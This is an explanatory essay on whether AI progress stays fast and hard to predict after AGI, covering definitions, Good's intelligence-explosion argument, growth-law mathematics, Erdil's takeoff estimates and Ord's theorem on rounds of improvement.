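# Whether AI progress stays fast and hard to predict after artificial general intelligence

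## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one, and some of their leaders think they have already succeeded. What happens to AI progress after AGI is a separate question from when AGI arrives.

Suppose such a system exists and companies can run as many copies as their computers allow. The next years might bring one large change, in which firms, laboratories and governments adopt the system, it improves only slowly, and life settles down again. Or they might bring a series of changes, each from systems more capable than the last, at dates nobody can predict. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suspect that a series of changes may be the better picture, though they do not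 rule out an early plateau.

### AGI, ASI and takeoff

Genewein and colleagues count a system as AGI once it does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models beat people at many things and fall short at others, so the first AGI will already be superhuman in many respects.

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large organisations of human experts in virtually every domain, which is a far higher bar than AGI. This rules out AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, because each excels at only one task. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, a date chosen so that the experts can't build an ASI to solve the problem for them. An ASI would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. An ASI may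 consist of millions of AI instances working together. A system that only matched human experts in every domain would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI.

Takeoff is the stretch of AI progress from roughly human-level systems to far more capable ones. It could last months or decades, although the word suggests speed.

Others define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognition and original thought as well. His test is whether a system given only the science known before 1901 can derive, without hints, the papers Einstein published in 1905 (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sets a much lower bar. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that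 generality and skill are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, has superhuman skill but is narrow. The first large language models were general, though barely articulate, so on his account AGI arrived with them.

Whether AGI exists by late 2026 therefore depends on whose standard one uses. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thinks "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and 62.7% in the standard set-up. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warned against taking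 even a perfect score as proof of AGI. The answer also depends on how reliable the system must be. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, and for about 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%. Hassabis thinks AGI is still two to three years away, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). At the start of the year he had said three to five.

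The choice of bar for AGI also affects what counts as evidence about progress after it. If the early language models were AGI, we already have several years of such evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. Under the median-human bar, this is weak evidence about progress after AGI, because in 2023 the best systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and so could add little to their own improvement.

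### Fast, abrupt, hard to predict

Arguments about takeoff often conflate three properties of AI progress. Progress is fast when capability rises a great deal in a year. It is abrupt when capability jumps far above its earlier trend. It is hard to predict when well-informed people give widely different forecasts without making obvious mistakes.

Any of these can occur without the other two. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that developers spend on the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, or about a millionfold in total. This growth is very fast, but it has been regular enough for forecasters to extrapolate it with some confidence.

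A jump can occur even when progress is predictable and slow overall. Imagine a weather service whose computing power grows by 5% a year through small upgrades. On a date announced two years earlier, it switches on a machine ten times as powerful and gains overnight what would have taken 47 years at the old rate. If it then returns to 5% a year for half a century, its progress over the whole period is slow, at least compared with anything in AI.

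Slow, smooth change can still be hard to predict. Suppose a quantity rises steadily, but experts disagree about whether it grows by 1% or 5% a year. After thirty years, it will have grown by about a third at the lower rate and more than quadrupled at the higher one. Fast change can also sometimes be predictable, as one forecast of AI's rapid progress suggests. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay on what the world would look like by 2026. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their guide to AI as Normal Technology, judge that his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, while those about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction.

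### Growth rates, doubling times and the S-shaped curve

A growth rate is the proportion by which a quantity rises in a given time, such as 50% a year, which is the same as a factor of 1.5. Growth is exponential when that rate stays constant, and the quantity then doubles at regular intervals. If it grows by a factor of g each year, its doubling time is ln 2 / ln g years, so savings at 5% annual interest double in about 14 years.

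The inputs to AI double much faster. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth factors of three inputs to estimate the growth of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The result is 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to 10-fold.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth if the rate holds for ten years |
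|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5× | 21 months | 58× |
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5× | 9 months | 9,500× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3× | 8 months | 59,000× |
| Effective compute | about 10× | 3.6 months | 10 billion× |

Capability need not grow at the same rate as these inputs. If each further gain of a given size takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, then growing effective compute tenfold a year produces one such gain a year, and capability rises linearly. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome, or anything in between, is possible.

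Growth can also be faster than exponential, and some formulas for it reach infinity at a finite date, but in finite systems frictions usually slow growth long before then. The result is an S-shaped curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then flat as it nears a ceiling, a level that growth approaches but does not pass. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, at first doubles every year, and has a ceiling of 1,000. On the standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, it reaches 31 after five years, compared with 32 under plain doubling. The logistic and doubling figures are 204 and 256 after eight years, 506 and 1,024 after ten, and 970 and 32,768 after fifteen. Ordinary measurement error would hide the difference for the first five years. A clean record of doubling therefore shows that the ceiling is not yet near, but it gives very little information about where the ceiling is.

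### Good's argument

The main reason to think that AGI might change the pace of progress is recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Older technologies have had similar loops. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that better chips run better tools for designing chips. But AI systems could take over a much larger share of the work of building their successors.

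The statistician I. J. Good (1962) worked out the idea by starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If engineers could build that, he thought, they could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He wrote that at this stage there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science".

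Good's better-known version dates from 1965, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, quotes it in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

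Both versions use the same adverb at the same point, where an argument is needed. Even if everything Good says before that word is true, an explosion does not follow. If the first machine has a capability of 100 on some scale, it might design a machine of 150, which designs one of 175, which designs one of 187.5, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. If each machine is instead 50% more capable than its designer, the series runs 150, 225, 337.5, and passes 1,000 with the sixth successor. Machines can design better machines in both cases, so that ability alone does not produce an explosion. Whether one happens depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before and on how long each round takes. Diminishing returns to research may shrink each gain relative to the last.

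Good's starting point is also well above AGI, since his machine beats every human at everything and a median-level system does not. But the loop might begin sooner. Genewein and colleagues find it plausible that AGI systems no better than human researchers would speed up AI research, simply because developers could run so many of them at high speed. Good was less sure about what the later machines would be like than about the explosion. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would make them all, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

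A weak form of the loop is already running. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. Chan and colleagues judge that the resulting productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but are probably approaching that level.

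### Four expectations

Some expect automated research to keep speeding itself up, so that advances that would have taken years take months or less. Chan and colleagues argue from preliminary evidence that this is possible. A more cautious view is that automation will produce a fast but limited burst of progress, until some friction cancels the gain. Genewein and colleagues take this possibility as seriously as continued acceleration. Others expect steady progress. According to 吴, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks AGI will blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to identify a change in the growth rate, even afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology" that should be treated like electricity or other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that its profound effects will arrive gradually.

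This last position is mainly about effects on society, and only secondarily about capability. It holds that a long causal chain connects the two. In the slide set *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages: a new capability (large language models), a product (an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals who make simple apps with it) and adaptation (extreme personalisation of software). Each stage has its own speed limits. Benefits and harms come from deployment, at the far end of the chain, so they can come slowly even while capability advances quickly.

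Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite evidence is that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. But by their own account, use rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so a single product change removed much of the barrier to adoption.

They do not think recursive improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the limits on building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the systems and better technical design cannot remove them. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. Anthropic's figures from 2026 make that view harder to defend, though the figures are for AI working under human direction,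 not a loop that runs by itself.

"Normal" does not mean predictable either, since they write that AI's social effects in three to five years are anyone's guess, even if capabilities stay where they are. They disagree less than it seems with those who expect progress inside the laboratories to accelerate. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) says that even a rapid intelligence explosion in the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work and people have to decide when to trust the systems. The two camps disagree about whether much more capable AI could itself remove such obstacles.

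## Growth laws and where they lead

Whether recursive improvement speeds up, holds steady or fades depends on how the rate of improvement changes as capability rises. Modellers usually start from the simplest equation that allows for all of these outcomes:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is the capability of AI systems on some numerical scale, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and the constant k scales that rate. The growth exponent p determines how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement, because doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p. With p = 0, better systems improve no faster than worse ones. With p = 1, systems that are twice as capable improve twice as fast, and with p = 1.5 they improve 2.8 times as fast. The value of p for AI research is an empirical question that depends on whether the gains from automated research outweigh diminishing returns.

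### Solving the equation

Collecting everything that involves A on one side gives A^(−p) dA = k dt. For any p other than 1, integrating from a starting capability A₀ at time zero then gives

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t]^(1/(1−p))

If p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and capability rises as a power of time. The curve is a straight line for p = 0, and in the long run it follows the square of time for p = 0.5 and the tenth power for p = 0.9. Every exponential eventually overtakes such a curve. The percentage growth rate falls toward zero, but capability itself keeps rising forever, so diminishing returns of this form never create a ceiling. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes growth in this case as decaying toward zero, which is true only of the percentage rate.

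If p is exactly 1, the solution is A(t) = A₀·e^(kt), ordinary exponential growth.

If p is above 1, then 1−p is negative. The bracket now shrinks as time passes, and A is 1 divided by a positive power of it, so capability goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero. Setting the bracket to zero and solving for t gives the date:

t* = A₀^(1−p) / ((p−1)·k)

This is hyperbolic growth. Doubling k halves the time until the singularity, and a higher starting capability also shortens it. As p falls towards 1, the singularity comes later, but it still comes at a finite time as long as p is above 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he showed that any exponent above 1 is enough.

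The example curves below all start at capability A = 1 and use k = 0.693 per year, which makes capability double every year when p = 1. The rate of improvement at A = 1 doesn't depend on p, so the curves start with the same slope and differ later only because of the exponent.

| Rise in capability | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.1 months |
| 2 to 4 | 20.3 months | 12 months | 7.2 months |
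| 4 to 8 | 28.7 months | 12 months | 5.1 months |
| 8 to 16 | 40.6 months | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| 1 to 1,024 (ten doublings) | 89 years | 10 years | 2.8 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. That factor is 1.41 for p = 0.5, so the doublings get longer, and 0.71 for p = 1.5, so they get shorter. The shrinking doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10.1 + 7.2 + 5.1 + 3.6 + … = 34.6 months, or about 2.9 years, matching the formula for t*.

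The three curves look much alike at first. Capability is 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3 after one year, and 2.9, 4 and 10.6 after two. The p = 1.5 curve passes one million about a day before t*, but it has no jump, because its near-vertical end follows the same equation as its gentle start.

### A test for infinity

The power law is a convenient choice, but AI progress may not follow it. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore lets the rate of improvement be any function f(A) of current capability, A, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and examines what happens.

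At a rate of f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb, from the starting level to infinity, gives

t* = ∫ 1/f(A) dA, from A₀ to infinity

If the integral converges, capability reaches infinity at the date it gives; otherwise, capability is finite at every date. Ord adds that f(A) has to stay above zero as A rises, since otherwise growth stops. For the power law, the integral converges to the same t* as before when p is above 1, and diverges when p is 1 or less.

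Mathematicians call this the Osgood criterion, and León shows in *An Osgood Criterion* that it still holds when certain kinds of random disturbance act on the growth. Cook (2024) points out in *Blow up in finite time* that modellers can apply it without first solving the equation, and that even a rough bound on the integral puts a bound on the date.

In terms of doublings, the criterion requires the doubling times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. Shrinking towards zero is not sufficient. If successive doublings took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total would grow very slowly but eventually exceed any number of years.

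### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The function f(A) = A·log A produces almost exactly this pattern. To solve dA/dt = k·A·log A with natural logarithms, let u = log A. Then du/dt = (1/A)·dA/dt = k·u, so the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. Capability itself is the exponential of an exponential:

A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

With k = 0.693 again and a starting value of 2, capability squares itself every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then 4.3 billion after five years. (Starting at 1 would produce no growth, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.) During the eighth year it overtakes a quantity that has grown a millionfold every year from the same start. But the integral of 1/(A·log A) is log(log A), which has no upper limit, so capability never becomes infinite. It reaches 1 followed by a hundred zeros after 8.4 years and 1 followed by a million zeros after 21.7.

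A growth rate that keeps rising does not prove that a singularity is coming. Ord gives a less extreme example, in which a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on. Its percentage growth rate rises without limit, but the quantity is still finite at every date.

The two kinds of growth are also hard to distinguish using a short record. In the example above, the second, third and fourth doublings take 7.0, 5.0 and 3.9 months under A·log A, and 7.2, 5.1 and 3.6 months under the power law with p = 1.5. The gap becomes obvious only later. The tenth doubling takes 50 days under A·log A and 14 under the power law. Ord points out that convergence depends on how f(A) behaves as A grows without limit, so measurements over a limited range can neither establish nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of f(A). He would still count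 a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for a singularity.

Ord suggests one way AI progress could fall into this intermediate class. If each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another's work, their total contribution is proportional to A·log A. Ray Kurzweil, a well-known popular writer on the singularity, gave a similar reason, a network effect, in the *Singularity is Near Appendix*. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and thought the trends to date matched a double exponential.

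If growth is smooth, though, the class is very narrow. Moravec had already found that squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back. Weaker modifications, such as A·log A·log(log A), give triple exponential and even faster growth without a singularity. Ord concedes that any additional drag on research could easily push growth out of this class, and would treat the class as little more than a footnote if improvement were continuous. But AI systems improve in rounds that take time, which makes the class much wider.

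### Two types of growth explosion

Before Ord, Aghion, Jones and Jones had distinguished two ways in which growth could leave its steady path, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but are finite at any given time. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Type I corresponds to Ord's super-exponential but non-singular growth, and Type II to his singular growth.

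| Rate of improvement f(A) | Path of capability over time | Class |
|---|---|---|
| √A (p = 0.5) | square of time | slower than exponential |
| A (p = 1) | exponential | exponential |
| A·log A | double exponential | Type I |
| A·(log A)² | exponential of 1/(t* − t) | Type II |
| A^1.5 (p = 1.5) | 1/(t* − t)², a hyperbola | Type II |
| e^A | minus the logarithm of (t* − t) | Type II |

Hyperbolic growth is thus only one kind of Type II growth. With f(A) = e^A, capability approaches infinity more slowly than any hyperbola but still reaches it in finite time.

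In the economists' models, Type I growth can arise from two quantities when one speeds up the growth of the other, without an exotic function such as A·log A. This happens if machines can do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, while technology improves at a steady rate that doesn't depend on them. The number of machines then grows at an ever faster rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe robots that double their numbers in the first year, triple them in the second, and so on. One robot would become about 40 million after ten years, with no singularity at any point.

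Type II can occur when machines take over research as well. Aghion and colleagues then obtain an equation that behaves like dA/dt = A^(1+φ), the power law with p = 1 + φ, where φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A becomes infinite in finite time only if φ is above zero. If ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, φ may well be negative, and the simple equation then gives a falling growth rate even though research no longer depends on humans.

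A singularity doesn't require full automation. In one version of the model, machines perform half the tasks in production and half in research, φ is 0.5, and plentiful machines can partly make up for scarce labour. Output still becomes infinite in finite time if doubling the stock of ideas raises output by more than about 41%. Jones notes in the margin of his own copy that the last step of the published proof was wrong, and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one. The result also depends heavily on how well machines can substitute for labour. If they are poorer substitutes than this version assumes, the tasks left to people limit growth.

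The typology also clears up an old confusion about the date of a forecast "singularity", which may mark either the start of a new kind of growth or the point at which a formula reaches infinity. Aghion and colleagues read the writer Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II singularity and Kurzweil, who gave the year as 2045, as predicting a Type I.

### What modellers mean by infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will really become infinite. Modellers expect their equations to stop matching reality before t*. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a singularity within six years in a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors. That date is best read as the latest time by which factors outside the model must begin to determine growth.

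David Roodman fitted a growth law of this kind to the history of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he takes a prediction of infinite output as a sign that a model loses accuracy outside a certain range of conditions, where a factor it omits begins to matter. One such factor is delay, because real innovations take time to adopt, while calculus represents innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. Delay rules out infinite output but, as Roodman says, not stupendous growth. Another factor is the depletion of natural resources. When he added it to a simulated economy, output took off and then collapsed.

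A law can be wrong about infinity and still describe almost the whole climb. Take p = 1.5 again, and add a term that brings improvement to a halt at a ceiling of one million:

dA/dt = k·A^1.5·(1 − A/1,000,000)

This curve lags the pure power law by less than an hour in reaching 1,000 and by less than a day in reaching 500,000. On the date when the pure law gives infinity, the capped quantity is about 695,000, and two days later it is at 99% of the ceiling. The power law therefore describes a 500,000-fold rise very well but is useless a few days later. Ord defends hyperbolic models in the same way, arguing that the period they fit may be short but the range of capability it covers may be enormous.

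But the law may also fail much earlier. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell objects that standard models extrapolate the returns to research far beyond the observed range. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there already are. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, he argues, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. If the ability to divide up research improves too slowly, automation might raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks a technological explosion is probable, so his argument mainly casts doubt on confident predictions of when it would happen.

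A measure can go to infinity because of how its scale is defined, without anything impossible happening. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which goes to infinity as a system's success rate climbs to 100%. Ord warns that popular measures of AI progress based on the length of tasks a system can complete behave similarly. A system could reach an infinite score by performing a fairly narrow set of tasks perfectly while still lacking abilities that people have.

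The choice of scale also affects whether growth looks exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially. A singularity would appear on both scales, because if a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm.

### Dating events after AGI

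Ege Erdil tried to turn a hyperbolic law into a timetable in Metaculus' *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an entry in the forecasting site's essay contest on AI progress. He measures two quantities as fractions of gross world product at the time of writing: x, the output of AI systems, and f, the resources that people devote to improving them. Before AGI, human effort drives improvement, and dx/dt = k·f^p. After AGI, AI can replace that effort, so its own output joins the resources:

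dx/dt = k·(x + f)^p

He uses a p of about 1.5, from Roodman's fit to the history of the world economy. He justifies this by noting that p has no units. Running human history a thousand times faster would change k but not p, so p might be the same for very different intelligent systems. Much of the argument depends on this possibility, because the estimate of p uses no data about AI.

He estimates k from AI revenue and investment. He puts AI revenue at $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment in 2021 at around $100 billion. As fractions of world output, revenue rose by 0.0001 on an investment of 0.001, so k is 0.0001 divided by 0.001^1.5, or about 3. If AGI arrived immediately and the world devoted its entire output to improving it, the starting value would be 1, and t*, the time from AGI to the singularity, would be 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. Gross world product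 would double for the first time after about 70 days.

The eight-month estimate depends heavily on these inputs. The figure for k comes from a single year of data on a loosely defined market. The same method would give a singularity in under three months if investment had been half as large, and in about 21 months if it had been twice as large. Erdil himself calls the spending assumption "fishy", because a rush to spend everything on AI would drive up the price of chips and other inputs. He thinks at most 10% to 20% of world output could go to AI. With that share of an economy the size of 2021's, the estimate rises from eight months to between 18 and 25.

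When Erdil replaces the fixed inputs with probability distributions, the median outcome is three months, and half of the outcomes fall between one month and one year. But his distribution for the size of the world economy when AGI arrives has a median about 90 times its size when he wrote. With a distribution that matches the expectations of Metaculus forecasters, the median outcome becomes one year, and half of the outcomes fall between four months and three years. Erdil concludes that the later AGI comes, the faster takeoff will be, because a richer world can invest more in it. If AGI arrives while the economy is still about as large as when he wrote, his other median values put the singularity roughly two and a half years later.

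All of this assumes a sudden switch from no AGI to AGI. In his second model, AI takes over research gradually, and a number ρ rises from 0 to 1 as AI replaces human effort. The exponent on AI's own contribution is then ρ·p, which passes 1 when ρ reaches two-thirds, so hyperbolic growth can begin before AGI arrives. He had too little data to estimate how ρ would rise, so he tried a range of paths. In most of them, economic growth sped up noticeably a year or two before AGI, and growth in the year before the singularity was typically 30% to 70%.

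Erdil concluded with 95% probability that AGI would have a big impact on economic growth years before any singularity. He gave a 75% probability that gross world product would double over eight years before it doubles over two, and 50% that it would double over four years before it doubles over one. These forecasts are about the economy, and the equation doesn't distinguish between what AI systems can do and what they earn, although slow adoption can make earnings lag behind capabilities.

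## The time each round of improvement takes

The growth laws above assume that capability feeds back into research continuously. In practice, a better way of training AI systems helps research only after developers have used it to design, train, test and deploy a new system. Until then, the old system does the research. Capability therefore rises in steps, and the pace of progress depends on how long each step takes as well as how much capability it adds.

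In many feedback loops, the steps are too short to notice. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl grows in steps of that length, and a continuous equation describes it well enough. But a round of AI improvement can take months or years, and a continuous equation can be wrong about which kinds of growth are possible when the steps are that long.

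### Why fixed rounds never reach infinity

Ord therefore tracks two quantities. A_n is capability after n rounds, and the generation time T_n is how long the nth round takes. Each round adds a gain that depends on the capability at its start:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose capability A starts at 1 and each round lasts three months and adds f(A) = A². Capability then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, and reaches about 11 trillion after 18 months. After two and a half years it has 209 digits but is still finite. Under the continuous law with the same numbers, capability becomes infinite after three months, when the round-by-round version has only risen from 1 to 2.

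Capability is finite on every date for any choice of f, because only finitely many rounds can finish by then and each adds a finite gain to a finite starting value. The rounds needn't be equally long, provided each takes at least some fixed minimum time, even one second.

This limit is easy to miss when progress is measured in doubling times. The sixth round in the example still takes three months, but it contains more than 21 doublings, or one every four days on average. Doubling times shrink towards zero as the rounds continue, yet no singularity follows. Overlapping projects don't remove the limit, because developers must still finish a system before it can contribute to its successor.

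### Ord's theorem

Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter fast enough. If the nth round takes 1/n years, for example, the rounds shorten too slowly, and their total time has no upper limit. Ten rounds take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4.

Now suppose the nth round takes 1/2^n years, so the rounds last six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into one year. The tenth ends less than nine hours before the year is over, and the twentieth ends 30 seconds before.

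Ord's theorem states that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity

If the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date and carry capability past every level. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Capability stays below a fixed level if the total gain is finite, however many rounds there are. This would happen to Good's machines if each gain were half the size of the last, even if they designed their successors in seconds.

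A can reach infinity in finite time even if each round adds only 1, or if the nth round adds only 1/n. The outcome depends mostly on how quickly the rounds get shorter, and a large gain per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's two extreme examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but A never reaches infinity because the nth round takes 1/n years. In the other, the nth round adds only 1/n, but A reaches infinity because that round takes 1/n^1.01 years.

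But the theorem is a poor guide to which process is ahead at any date that matters to people. If both start at 1, the process that never becomes infinite reaches a 620-digit number in 25 months. The other has only reached about 70 after 50 years, and becomes infinite after about 101 years.

Ord thinks developers are highly unlikely to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the default in this model.

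### Computers that speed up their own designers

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed an early model in which the rounds shrink fast enough that their total time is finite. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. They take two years to double the computers' speed and then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

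The original model also includes money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while human computer scientists do the research, and every two years once AI has doubled the research effort. Let c be the size of the research community, with the human one as 1, let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and let R be annual spending on AI researchers. Then

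dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys AI equal to the whole human community. In the equations, the research community then becomes infinite in just over four and a half years. This takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending and more than 21 with a hundredth, so a hundredfold budget cut makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations break down, but he still thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years predicted for a tenth of the spending.

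In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) asked how much the speed-up could weaken before the singularity disappeared. He first assumed that each advance multiplies the effect of the others. For example, if a better algorithm, a simpler processor and a denser circuit each doubled performance, together they would raise it eightfold. He called this assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then found that computing power still reaches infinity in a finite time if it grows only as the square of knowledge. If it grows in proportion to knowledge, it increases exponentially and there is no singularity.

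Ord restates Moravec's work in terms of rounds. If the first generation of machines takes two years to produce the next, and a machine twice as fast needs half the time, the rounds have these lengths:

| Round | nth machine n times as fast | nth machine n² times as fast | Speed doubles every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 6 months | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 months | 2.7 months | 6 months |
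| 10 | 2.4 months | 7 days | 34 hours |
| 20 | 5 weeks | 44 hours | 2 minutes |
| Time for infinitely many rounds | infinite | 3.3 years | 4 years |

The borderline is only slightly above a linear speed-up, near n·log n·log(log n) and so on. The same kind of threshold separates singular growth from other growth in the continuous model.

Moravec also considered a case in which people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. If computing speed at first doubles every two years, computers contribute less than 1% as much as people 14 years before the singularity, about half as much three years before it, and almost ten times as much three and a half months before it. An observer would see little sign of the loop for most of this process.

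In the twentieth round, the AI researchers would have to design, manufacture and move onto a new generation of chips in two minutes (last column of the table), which is unrealistic. Faster thinking shortens the design work but not the time a factory needs. Ord adds that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement has taken ever more researchers and capital, and that physics limits how far chips can improve. Solomonoff knew that falling costs had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that for those not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

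### How long real rounds take

In practice, some rounds of improvement take far longer than others. Ord roughly estimates that it takes seconds to redesign a scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work), months to design better pretraining (the long first stage of training), and decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips.

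Chan and colleagues report that frontier training runs can currently take three months or more. A singularity would require these runs to get shorter, but they have been getting longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, examined 38 large language models in 2025 and found that training time at the frontier had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

Competition limits the useful length of a training run. In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued that runs of more than 14 to 15 months would be outperformed by runs that started later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI later lowered the estimate to about nine months and expected frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

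A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date and uses the chips and algorithms available when it starts, which improve at a rate g. The training achieved by a run of length L is then proportional to L·e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. So g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4 per year, and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms made ten years' progress every year, the best length would fall to about a month. Faster progress would give companies a strong reason to shorten their runs.

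Post-training, the later stage that refines a model's skills and behaviour, has traditionally been much shorter than pre-training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says it is becoming longer and more central. Few public figures show how long it takes, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report generation times for both stages.

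*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* counts two months between the releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February 2026, and its Mythos Preview, on 7 April. But developers can work on several models at once, so each may have taken much longer than two months to build.

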